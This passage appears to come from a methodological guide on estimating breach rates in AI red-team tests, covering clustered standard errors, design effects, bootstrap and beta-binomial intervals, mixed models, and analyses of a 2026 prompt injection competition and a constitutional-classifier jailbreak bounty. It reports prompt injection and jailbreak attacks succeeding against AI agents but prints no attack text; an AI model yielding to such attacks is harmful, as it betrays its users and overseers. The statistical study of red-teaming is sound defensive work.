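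A cluster contains *m* scores and *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different scores, so its number of breaches has variance:

*m* × *p*(1 − *p*) + *m*(*m* − 1) × *ρp*(1 − *p*)

There are *n*/*m* independent clusters. Adding their variances and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the observed breach rate:

Var(*p̂*) = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for independent attempts. The factor 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* is the *design effect*, which survey statisticians have used since Leslie Kish's work in 1965. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the *effective number of attempts*, the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise estimate.

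Even weak correlation matters when clusters are large. With *ρ* = 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9 for clusters of 10 and 3.4 for clusters of 25. With clusters of 25, the effective number of attempts is only 29% of the actual number. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures the correlation on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. For differences in score between similarly ranked models, the median *ρ* was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. One pair of models had a *ρ* of 0.036 and a design effect of 31.5, because the gap between them came mostly from particular subjects.

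The formula assumes clusters of equal size. If sizes vary, a common approximation replaces *m* with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by *n*. This adjustment can be large in public contests, where a few attackers may make most of the attempts. Suppose one of 60 attackers made 1,500 of the 3,000 attempts and the others shared the rest equally. The replacement for *m* would be about 763. With a *ρ* of 0.135, the design effect would be over 100, and the 3,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 29 independent ones.

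Testers should estimate *ρ* separately for each test condition. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows why, using repeated judgments of the same answers. An accurate judge accepts nearly all correct answers and rejects nearly all incorrect ones, so pooling the two groups makes its repeated judgments look strongly correlated even if its errors are independent. Similarly, if a red-team test pooled attackers who faced a permissive policy with attackers who faced a strict one, the difference between the policies would look like correlation among each attacker's attempts.

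### Working through the invented test

A tester doesn't need to know *ρ* in advance to correct the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought *clustered standard errors* from the social sciences into language-model testing. If *s*ᵢ,c is the score of attempt *i* in cluster *c*, and *s̄* is the average score, his formula is:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σc Σi Σj≠i (*s*ᵢ,c − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ,c − *s̄*) ]

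SE is the ordinary standard error. The triple sum covers every pair of attempts within each cluster. A pair increases the sum when both outcomes are above average or both are below, and decreases it when one is above and the other below. Miller describes the result as a sliding scale. If outcomes within a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

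The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same math questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

For a breach rate, the formula becomes simple enough to work out by hand. It uses the squared difference between each attacker's number of breaches and the number expected at the average rate. In the invented test, the expected number is 1% of 50, or 0.5.

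| Attackers | Breaches | Difference from 0.5 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 12 | 11.5 | 132.25 |
| Attacker B | 8 | 7.5 | 56.25 |
| Attacker C | 4 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| Attacker D | 3 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Attacker E | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Attacker F | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The other 54 attackers | 0 each | −0.5 each | 13.50 in total |
| All 60 attackers | 30 | 0 | 223.00 |

The square root of 223 is 14.93, and dividing it by 3,000 gives a clustered standard error of 0.498 percentage points. Many statistical programs first multiply the sum by 60/59, because the average rate comes from the same 60 attackers. This raises the standard error to 0.502 points. Both results are about 0.50 points, compared with 0.18 if the attempts were independent.

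The remaining quantities follow from the corrected figure:

- The design effect is (0.502 / 0.1817)², or about 7.6.
- The effective number of attempts is 3,000 / 7.64, or about 393.
- The intraclass correlation is (7.64 − 1) / 49, or about 0.135.

A tester can compute a Wilson interval from just a rate and a number of attempts, here 1% and 393. The interval runs from 0.39% to 2.56%, which corresponds to a block rate between 97.4% and 99.6%. Clustering makes it about three times as wide as the interval for 3,000 independent attempts, which ran from 0.70% to 1.42%.

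The clustered standard error allows for any pattern of dependence within an attacker's 50 attempts, including attempts that build on earlier replies. Kaur's rule that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial would give this test only 60 trials. That count is right for the share of attackers who succeed. It is too low for the breach rate per attempt, because the similarity measured among each attacker's attempts shows that the 50 together are worth more than one independent trial. Both calculations require the attackers to be independent of one another.

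### More attackers or more attempts

Writing *G* for the number of clusters, the variance formula becomes:

Var(*p̂*) = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *G*] × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*]

As *m* grows, only the second term in the last bracket shrinks. If the 60 attackers in the invented test each made an unlimited number of attempts with the same *ρ*, the standard error would fall only from 0.50 to 0.47 points. The effective number of attempts cannot exceed *G*/*ρ*, which is about 440 here. If 300 attackers made 10 attempts each, the total would still be 3,000, but the design effect would be 2.2 and the standard error 0.27 points.

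Field researchers face the same choice. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* notes that smaller clusters reduce the design effect, which can partly make up for a smaller sample. A design effect of 2 in a survey of 30 clusters with 30 people each implies a *ρ* of 1/29, or about 0.03. In red-team tests, attackers also learn as they go. Someone who needs 30 tries to find a weakness won't find it in a test that allows 10, so splitting the same number of attempts among more people can change the breach rate itself as well as the precision of the estimate.

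When prompts are repeated, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each prompt and then computing the standard error from those averages. Repeating a prompt averages out the randomness in the model's responses, but not the differences between prompts.

### The cluster bootstrap and the beta-binomial model

The *cluster bootstrap* replaces the formula with resampling. It draws 60 attackers at random from the 60 in the data, allowing repeats, so some attackers may appear twice and others not at all. It includes all 50 attempts each time an attacker is drawn. It repeats this thousands of times and records the breach rate each time. For the invented test, the middle 95% of these rates runs from about 0.2% to 2.1%. Resampling individual attempts instead would break up the clusters and reproduce the interval that was too narrow.

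Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, describe a benchmark that reports attack success rates with both unclustered Wilson intervals and bootstrap intervals clustered by test case. If the two disagree, the clustered interval is the better guide to how the system would do on new cases.

Two methods that both allow for clustering can also disagree. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies errors in notes that an AI agent keeps for itself, using 360 runs on 36 facts. Its estimated *ρ* of 0.077 gives a design effect of 1.69. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 1.69 gave an interval for the effect of interest from −0.03 to 0.23, which includes zero, while the cluster bootstrap gave 0.006 to 0.24, which excludes it. The paper accepts the bootstrap interval on the grounds that the design effect is a rule of thumb. This is defensible, but bootstrap intervals also tend to be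 too narrow when there are few clusters. A result that depends on the choice of method is weak evidence, and testers should choose the method before they see the data.

The *beta-binomial model* represents the clusters explicitly by giving each attacker a personal breach rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Every attempt by that attacker succeeds with that probability. For a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, the average breach rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and the intraclass correlation is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). Fitting the model to the invented test by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the data most probable, gives an average rate of about 0.95% and a *ρ* of about 0.19. The 95% interval for the average rate, based on how quickly the likelihood falls from its peak, runs from about 0.3% to 3.5%. Its upper end is well above those of the other methods because the model allows for rare,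 highly successful attackers who did not take part in the test.

Bowyer and colleagues compared these approaches in simulations with at most 100 data points. They drew an overall success rate *θ* at random between 0% and 100%, then drew each cluster's own rate from Beta(*dθ*, *d*(1 − *θ*)), where a small *d* means strong correlation. The ordinary and clustered normal intervals covered the true rate too rarely, as did the bootstrap intervals and the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignored the clusters. Only a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. To fit it, the researchers drew many pairs of *θ* and *d* from the prior, weighted each pair by how probable it made the data, and resampled the pairs using those weights.

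This comparison favored the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the same model and prior that the method uses. Real attackers may not follow a beta distribution. The prior also needs changing for red-team tests. It gives *d* an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Since *ρ* equals 1/(*d* + 1), this puts a probability of only about 0.01% on *ρ* being below 0.1, and 50% on it being above 0.59. Only a test with many breaches would correct such a prior.

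The simulations show a weakness in the clustered standard error. In the invented test, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 clustered standard errors is 0.02% to 1.98%. The lower end is almost zero even though breaches occurred, and the upper end is below those of the Wilson and beta-binomial intervals. Clustering corrects the width of the normal interval but leaves it symmetric, which doesn't suit a rate near 0%.

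### Clustering by attacker and scenario at once

Many tests have more than one kind of cluster, because two attempts can be correlated when they share an attacker, a goal or both. Clustering by attacker alone misses the correlation between attempts by different attackers at the same easy goal.

The standard correction adds the two clustered variances and subtracts the part counted twice:

*V* = *V*(attacker) + *V*(goal) − *V*(attacker and goal)

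The last term treats each combination of an attacker and a goal as its own cluster. Suppose that each attacker in the invented test made five attempts at each of ten goals, and that five of the goals accounted for 15, 6, 4, 3 and 2 breaches and the others for none. The expected number is 3 per goal, and the squared differences from it add up to 200. The sum for attackers is 223, as before. The sum for the 600 combinations depends on which attackers breached which goals, and one possible arrangement gives 74.5. The total is then 223 + 200 − 74.5 = 348.5, and the standard error rises from 0.50 to 0.62 points.

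The tester can cluster by attacker alone if the claim covers only these ten goals, but has to cluster by goal as well if it covers a wider set. Ten goals are a small sample of that wider set, so the estimate of how much the variation between goals adds to the uncertainty is rough.

### When there are few clusters

All of these methods estimate the variation between clusters from the data, so the standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters. Statisticians describe this with *degrees of freedom* (df), roughly the number of clusters minus one in a simple design. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out the rules that the US health-statistics agency uses for its own publications. The agency sends an estimate for review if it has fewer than 8 degrees of freedom, because the standard error of the estimated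 variance is then at least half the variance itself. As a fraction of the variance, that standard error is approximately √(2/df).

The invented test has 59 degrees of freedom, which would put the relative error of its variance at about 18%. That is too low, because the approximation works best when many clusters contribute to the variance, and attacker A alone accounts for 59% of the sum of squares. Without A, the test would have 18 breaches in 2,950 attempts (0.61%), the design effect would fall from 7.6 to 5.0, and *ρ* would fall from 0.135 to about 0.08. If one person can change the results that much, the number of attackers who succeeded is a better indicator of the estimate's reliability than the number who took part.

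It therefore helps to show how the interval changes with *ρ*. For the observed rate of 1%, the Wilson interval calculated from the effective number of attempts runs from 0.52% to 1.91% if *ρ* is 0.05, and from 0.27% to 3.66% if *ρ* is 0.3. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* includes a similar caution about its own estimates of *ρ*, which come from only 14 clusters.

### The dispute over exact intervals

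Kaur advises against computing the Clopper-Pearson interval from the effective number of attempts. The interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, for which its coverage is guaranteed. The effective number is usually a fraction and, in Kaur's view, isn't a sample size in the required sense. Kaur recommends reporting the Clopper-Pearson interval for the actual counts, together with a second interval that models the clustering. The second interval can come from a beta-binomial model or from generalized estimating equations, a regression method for grouped data. For a single rate from equal-sized clusters, though, generalized estimating equations give essentially the clustered standard error and have the same problem near 0%.

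Survey statisticians have used exact intervals on the effective number for decades. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed the method for rare outcomes, such as HIV infection and cocaine use in national surveys. In simulations they called limited, it had better coverage than intervals based on the normal distribution, a logit transformation or a Poisson approximation. The method multiplies the observed rate by the effective number to get an effective count of events, then takes the limits from beta distributions, which accept fractional counts. An adjustment reduces the effective number when there are few degrees of freedom.

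The US health-statistics agency made this method its standard for survey percentages. CDC's *Statistical reliability of estimates* describes it as generally conservative and as an improvement on the normal interval. For the invented test, the adjustment lowers the effective number from 393 to 377, and the interval runs from 0.26% to 2.61%. The result would meet the agency's conditions for publication, which include an effective number of at least 30 and at least 8 degrees of freedom. They also require at least one event when the interval is no wider than 5 percentage points.

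The same approach works for other intervals. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the Wilson interval by putting the effective number into its defining equation. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, simulated seven alternatives to the normal interval. The statistical software SAS, as documented in *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, offers such alternatives but uses the normal interval by default, so a tester has to select a better one.

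Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, call the version of the Wilson interval for complex samples "ad hoc" and propose another method. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* concerns a New Zealand gambling survey that found rates of 1.3% and 0.5%. The researchers wanted to use Graubard and Korn's method but worried that their survey was too different from the one in the original simulations, because it had small clusters and widely varying weights. Red-team tests also differ from health surveys, since a handful of attackers may produce every breach.

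| Method | 95% interval for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Wilson, attempts treated as independent | 0.70% to 1.42% |
| Normal, clustered standard error | 0.02% to 1.98% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.2% to 2.1% |
| Wilson on the effective number | 0.39% to 2.56% |
| Clopper-Pearson on the effective number | 0.26% to 2.61% |
| Beta-binomial, likelihood-based | 0.3% to 3.5% |

The formulas handle fractions without difficulty. Kaur's stronger objection is that the design effect corrects only the variance, while an interval for a rare event also depends on the shape of the distribution, which is why the beta-binomial interval extends further upward. Exact and Wilson intervals on the effective number are reasonable approximations when a fair number of attackers have succeeded. When only a few have, as here, the tester should also report a beta-binomial interval. For a safety claim, it is prudent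 to use the higher of the two upper limits.

### Zero breaches

These corrections fail when no attempt succeeds. Every attacker has the same result, so the clustered standard error is zero, and the cluster bootstrap, like the ordinary one, returns an interval from 0% to 0%. The data contain no information about *ρ*, because a system that nobody can breach and one that only a rare expert can breach could both produce these results.

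The effective number is undefined too, since it requires dividing zero by zero. Parker and colleagues tell the agency's analysts to use the actual sample size then, and to send the estimate for statistical review. For 3,000 clean attempts, this gives a two-sided upper limit of 0.12%, the same limit as for independent attempts. The review is a sensible safeguard for a national survey, but a red-team report that used the calculation without the review would overstate its evidence.

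A better approach is to assume values of *ρ* and compute a bound for each. In the beta-binomial model, the probability that one attacker fails *m* times in a row is:

Pr(no breaches) = [*b* / (*a* + *b*)] × [(*b* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1)] × … × [(*b* + *m* − 1) / (*a* + *b* + *m* − 1)]

Here *a* = *p*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*. Raising this probability to the power of 60 gives the chance that all 60 attackers fail. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. The rule of three follows from the same reasoning. The table compares this bound with the one from putting the effective number into the formula for independent attempts.

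| Assumed *ρ* | Beta-binomial bound | Bound from the effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| 0.05 | 0.20% | 0.34% |
| 0.1 | 0.29% | 0.59% |
| 0.3 | 0.64% | 1.56% |
| 0.5 | 1.11% | 2.51% |
| 1 (identical within each attacker) | 4.87% | 4.87% |

The two columns agree at the extremes, but when *ρ* is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, the second bound is more than twice the first. At a *ρ* of 0.1, an attacker's 50 tries count as about 8.5 independent ones according to the design effect, but as about 17 when the beta-binomial model is used to calculate the chance of a clean record. This supports Kaur's description of the effective number as a first-order heuristic, although the heuristic is cautious here.

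The beta-binomial bound also depends on an assumption that we can't test from a record with no successful attacks. If about one attacker in 20 would succeed on roughly 10% of tries and the rest never would, *ρ* would also be 0.1, but the upper bound would be 0.51% instead of 0.29%.

One bound needs no assumption about *ρ* or the shape of the distribution. If none of 60 independent attackers succeeded in 50 attempts each, then with 95% confidence, at most 4.87% of such attackers would succeed within 50 attempts. The breach rate per attempt can't be higher than that share, so 4.87% also limits the breach rate, however each attacker's attempts depend on one another. This limit is very cautious because it allows for attackers who succeed on every attempt.

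To narrow the range, a tester needs evidence about *ρ* from another source. An earlier version of the system may have had enough breaches to estimate it. If that version had produced the invented test's results, its *ρ* of 0.135 would give a bound of 0.35%. The tester could also estimate *ρ* from a positive control, or from a more common event in the same test, such as forbidden requests that a policy check then denied. These estimates may not apply exactly, because the correlation can differ between common and rare events, so the range should extend some way above the estimate used.

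A report could put the result like this: "No breaches occurred in 3,000 attempts by 60 attackers, who made 50 attempts each. The 95% upper bound on the breach rate is 0.10% if attempts were independent, 0.29% if the intraclass correlation was 0.1, and 0.64% if it was 0.3." A reader who considers a correlation of 0.3 plausible can conclude that the block rate is at least 99.36%, instead of the 99.9% calculated by treating attempts as independent.

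## Attackers of unequal skill

The design effect accounts for the uncertainty that differences between attackers add to an overall breach rate. When attackers differ as much as they do in the invented test, the rate itself is also harder to interpret. The average of 1% describes neither attacker A, who succeeded on 24% of attempts, nor the 54 of 60 attackers who never succeeded.

### Three rates from one test

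The same 3,000 attempts give three rates, which are useful for different decisions.

| Rate | Result | 95% interval | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches per attempt | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 0.39% to 2.56% | Breaches from a given volume of attempts |
| Attackers who ever succeeded | 6 of 60 (10%) | 3.8% to 20.5% | Attackers who get through, with 50 tries each |
| Best attacker's breaches per attempt | 12 of 50 (24%) | 13% to 38% | How the system fares against a skilled opponent |

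A bank that loses a similar amount in each breach should use the first rate. If it expects 10,000 attempts by attackers like these, it should plan for about 100 breaches, with an interval of 39 to 256. The second rate matters more when an attacker's first success does most of the damage, for example by revealing how to make a weapon. Among 1,000 such attackers with 50 tries each, about 100 would succeed at least once, and more would succeed if they had more tries.

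The third rate is the relevant one when a single skilled opponent could cause unacceptable harm, but it is also the least reliable. The tester picks the best attacker after seeing the results, so the highest rate probably includes some luck. The exact interval of 13% to 38% does not correct for this selection, and it assumes that A's attempts were independent.

The beta-binomial model from the previous section can correct for luck by combining each attacker's record with the distribution of skill in the whole group, a method called *partial pooling*. It lowers the estimate for A only slightly, from 24% to 22%, because 50 attempts are a lot of evidence about one person. It would lower the estimate much more, from 40% to 22%, for an attacker who succeeded on 2 of 5 attempts. For an attacker with no breaches in 50 attempts, it raises the estimate from zero to 0.07%.

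The highest rate also depends on how many people take part. If the tester had recruited only 10 of these 60 attackers at random, the group would have included A one time in six and would have produced no breaches 32% of the time.

### When persistence goes with skill

Every attacker in the invented test makes 50 attempts, so averaging over attempts and averaging over attackers give the same 1%. In an open contest, people decide for themselves how long to continue. If attacker *i* makes *n*ᵢ attempts and breaches the system at rate *p*ᵢ, the two averages are related as follows:

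attempt-weighted rate = attacker-weighted rate + Cov(*n*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) / *n̄*

Here *n̄* is the average number of attempts, and the covariance is positive if skilled attackers make more attempts than others. If the six successful attackers kept their breach rates but made 250 attempts each, and the other 54 shared the remaining 1,500, then 150 of the 3,000 attempts would be breaches, a rate of 5%. The attacker-weighted rate would still be 1%. The headline block rate would fall from 99% to 95%, although neither the system nor anyone's skill had changed.

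The opposite happens when attackers leave once they succeed. If the six made only 10 attempts each and the others made 2,940 in total, the expected number of breaches would be 6, and the headline block rate would be 99.8%.

Attacker-weighted averages can be biased when people choose when to stop. Someone who has a 24% chance of success on each attempt and stops at the first success will have an observed success rate of 45% on average, partly because they will sometimes succeed on the first attempt, for an observed rate of 100%. A tester can avoid this bias by fixing the number of attempts in advance or by modeling the stopping rule.

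The right average depends on the purpose. The attempt-weighted rate works for forecasting breaches if real attackers persist in the same pattern as the test's attackers. This similarity is doubtful when prizes determined who continued, so the tester should publish both rates and the number of attempts by each attacker.

### Dividing a testing budget

Unequal skill also affects the best use of a testing budget. Let τ² be the variance of the attackers' own breach rates, and let *w* be the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which measures the luck in a single attempt. With *G* attackers making *m* attempts each, the variance of the observed rate has two parts:

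Var(*p̂*) = τ²/*G* + *w*/(*Gm*)

In the invented test, τ² is about 0.0013 (a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points between attackers) and *w* is about 0.0086. The first term makes up 89% of the total variance. Extra tries per attacker don't reduce that term, so recruiting more attackers lowers the total variance more than adding tries does, as shown in the previous section.

Recruiting an attacker also costs money. If a new attacker costs *c* times as much as one more attempt, the most precise design for a fixed budget has this many attempts per attacker:

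*m* = √[*c* × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*]

With the invented test's *ρ* of 0.135 and a *c* of 50, the best number of attempts per attacker is about 18. For the cost of the original test, a tester could hire 88 attackers for 18 attempts each. The standard error would fall from 0.50 points to 0.45, with about half as many attempts. This assumes that attackers' skill doesn't change during the test.

The first term disappears if the claim covers only the 60 people who took part. If their skill stays constant, their combined breach rate over further attempts has a standard error of 0.17 points. NIST draws the same distinction for benchmarks, between the fixed questions and the wider set of similar questions.

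### A mixed logistic model

The two-part formula handles one source of variation. When attackers try several scenarios against several systems, a *mixed model* can estimate all the sources together. It combines fixed effects, for the particular things the tester wants to compare, with random effects, for groups that represent a wider population. Defense testers already use such models. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that the simplest version can allow for day-to-day changes in a system's performance, so that the results apply beyond the few days of testing.

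The model starts by converting each breach probability to log-odds:

logit(*p*) = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

In log-odds, a rate of 1% becomes −4.60 and a rate of 24% becomes −1.15. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add the effects of attacker, scenario and system without predicting a rate below 0% or above 100%.

Next, the tester gives each attacker a personal deviation *u*ᵢ from a middle value μ:

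logit(*p*ᵢ) = μ + *u*ᵢ, with *u*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, σᵤ²)

The tester estimates the spread σᵤ from the data. If an attacker of median skill has a breach rate of 0.1% and σᵤ is 2, the average rate across all attackers is 0.64%, because a few skilled attackers raise it. A report that converted the middle value, μ, back to a percentage and called it the breach rate would understate the risk by a factor of about six.

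Scenarios also differ in difficulty, so the tester adds a second random effect, *v*ⱼ. The systems get fixed effects βₖ, because the tester cares about these systems in particular:

logit(*p*ᵢⱼₖ) = μ + βₖ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

One system is the reference, with a β of zero. The last step is to add interactions if the data allow it, since an attacker may be unusually good against one system. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a large statistical model of this kind to 29,923 results from 54 AI models, 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and nine benchmarks. It includes interactions because an AI model that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another, which can change rankings even when the average effects stay the same.

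The tester calculates a block rate by averaging the predicted probabilities over the estimated distributions of attackers and scenarios. If the claim is about the same attackers and scenarios that were tested, the tester uses their individual estimates instead.

#### What NIST and the UK institute found

The evidence for these mixed models comes mostly from benchmarks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST's report AI 800-3, tested them on simulated data and on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. For accuracy on the wider set of questions, the mixed models gave similar estimates to ordinary averages but with narrower intervals. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two reasoning tasks, a set of language models scored about 83% on average,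 but on one of the tasks their answers to each question were more consistent and the differences between questions were larger.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. NIST says the gain holds when the model is well specified, and mixed models provide some ways to check this. The equation above assumes that attempts are independent after accounting for attacker, scenario and system, and that skill is normally distributed on the log-odds scale. The normality assumption is hard to check in the invented test because 50 attempts per attacker can't show whether the 54 attackers without a breach all have low rates or some have no chance at all.

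*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits similar models with Bayesian methods. In one example of the weighting problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two subjects. In a red-team test, the same approach would keep one prolific attacker from dominating the estimate.

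Their framework is meant to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, because partial pooling uses data from the other groups to help estimate each group's result. With so little data, the priors strongly affect the results. In their examples, the prior for overall performance puts 95% of its probability on success rates between 12% and 88%. Under that prior, a breach rate of 1% or less would have a probability of about one in 460,000. Some of the priors for differences between groups put about 95% of their probability on a standard deviation below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Attackers A and F in the invented test are 2.7 apart on that scale.

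These priors may be reasonable for benchmark subjects, but a red-team tester would have to replace them. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before the analysis, which would expose the problem. They also run the fitting algorithm from four starting points and check that the results agree, which tests the computation but not the assumptions.

### The 2026 prompt injection competition

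The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed shows how unequal contributions can be. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with software tools, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer screen. The reported results exclude the first four scenarios, which came from a pilot round. Participants chose their own targets, but the organizers hid the models' names and varied the default model from person to person.

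The 8,648 breaches were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The breach rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. The average participant made about 585 attempts, but the top 50, or 11% of participants, accounted for about 88% each of the attempts, submissions and breaches.

If the 50 people who made the most attempts were also the 50 with the most breaches, they succeeded on about 3.2% of attempts, the same rate as everyone else, and persistence would have had little to do with skill. But the two groups may have been different people, and the published shares don't show whether they were. The organizers warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. Calculating an attacker-weighted rate would require each person's record.

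The concentration has a large effect on precision. The organizers report a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for scenarios with software tools, and similarly narrow intervals for the other two settings. Together, intervals this narrow would require roughly 200,000 independent attempts, so they can't include much allowance for clustering. Even if the top 50 had shared their 88% equally, the average cluster size in the design-effect formula would be about 4,200. An intraclass correlation of 0.01 would then give a design effect of 43 and increase the margin of error for the overall rate of 3.2% from 0.07 to 0.43 percentage points. The 0.01 is an assumption, but it is far below the 0.135 in the invented test.

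The organizers argue that the differences between systems come from the systems, not from who attacked them. Most models faced 130 to 160 different people, and the number of people had no clear relationship to the breach rate. This is useful evidence, but a count of people doesn't show how skilled they were or how long they tried. The difference between breach rates of 0.5% and 8.5% is probably too large to come from attackers alone. Smaller differences, such as the one between 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, are much less certain.

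CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, written by the NIST center that helped with the analysis, argues that such contests give a better idea of how defenses will hold up because people adapt their attacks to the target. That is a good reason to hold contests, but more to find weaknesses than to measure a rate, because the rate is hard to interpret when attackers adapt and choose their own targets.

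### Recruitment, rewards and instructions

Contest participants are volunteers, and nobody has a list of real attackers from which to draw a random sample. The resulting error could go in either direction. Prizes may attract specialists who are better than most criminals, but an open contest also attracts beginners. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that most attempts in a contest may come from people who are inexperienced or who keep submitting the same thing, so that the average understates what a competent attacker could do.

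Rewards also influence what attackers try. A contest that pays for every breach encourages them to repeat a method that works, which raises the breach rate per attempt. Paying only for new goals lowers the rate, because it encourages attackers to move on to another goal after each breach. If the rewards change between two tests, the two breach rates therefore don't measure the same thing.

The wording of the instructions also affects success rates, at least for automated attackers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions. The same attacking model used each version to produce 100 attacks against each of five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success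 rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%).

Each set of instructions came from one of five originals, which determined whether it had examples or definitions. The researchers acknowledge that other differences between the originals could explain part of these two effects. The evidence is stronger for the effect of how precisely the instructions named the harm, because the researchers varied this deliberately. Success rates were 18.3% for the broadest wording, 16.1% for the intermediate one and 17.3% for the most specific.

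Feffer and colleagues used a mixed logistic model with random effects for the target model, the type of harm and the original instructions. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 1.31 for target models and 1.24 for types of harm. They conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of target. But these estimates are rough because the study had only five targets and three types of harm. By the approximation in the previous section, a variance estimated from three groups has a standard error as large as the variance itself. The study also used one attacker at a time, so we can't estimate from it how much attackers vary. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model, all success rates rose.

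According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the make-up of the red team, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can also affect results significantly. Testers should report these factors and keep them the same across the tests they compare.

### Learning during a test

Attackers learn, so their breach rates may not stay constant, as assumed so far. Suppose that attacker A failed 38 times, found a weakness, and then used it successfully 12 times in a row. A's overall breach rate would be 24%, but it was 0% before the discovery and 100% after it. The overall rate would depend mainly on when the test ended. A would have had no breaches with a limit of 38 attempts, and might have had 62 with a limit of 100.

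This is the best argument for counting an adaptive campaign as one trial, as Kaur proposes. The 12 breaches came from one discovery, and repeating it adds little evidence about how often attackers find weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found a similar case in the 2026 competition, where 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, all came from one participant. Those attacks count as one event when estimating how often people discover such an attack, but all 63 matter when estimating the damage once someone has discovered it.

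A tester can therefore report both the share of campaigns that found a weakness and the breach rate after the first success. They can also add the attempt number to the mixed model, which allows the estimated probability of a breach to rise as each attacker gains experience. This model needs the order of the attempts, which a table of totals doesn't preserve.

Pooled contest results can hide learning, because the overall success rate can stay constant if experienced attackers improve while weaker newcomers join. This may have happened in the competition, where total breaches rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model and the organizers concluded that the success rate stayed about constant. For several models, breaches increased faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because people had found effective attacks and reused them. Participants could also apply what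 they learned from one model to another, so the attempts against different models weren't independent.

### Measuring effort in hours

If a campaign is the unit, the number of messages is a poor measure of how hard people tried, so some testers measure time instead. Anthropic ran an early large program of this kind to test *constitutional classifiers*, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 405 of 800 applicants received invitations. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

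Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets detailed answers to most or all of the forbidden questions in a subject. They submitted 113 reports, and none succeeded on all ten target questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. The version they attacked was too strict for normal use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

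The researchers estimated the time spent by dividing the usage logs into short periods and counting those in which each person was active. They then calibrated the totals against hours that participants reported in a paid survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers note that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

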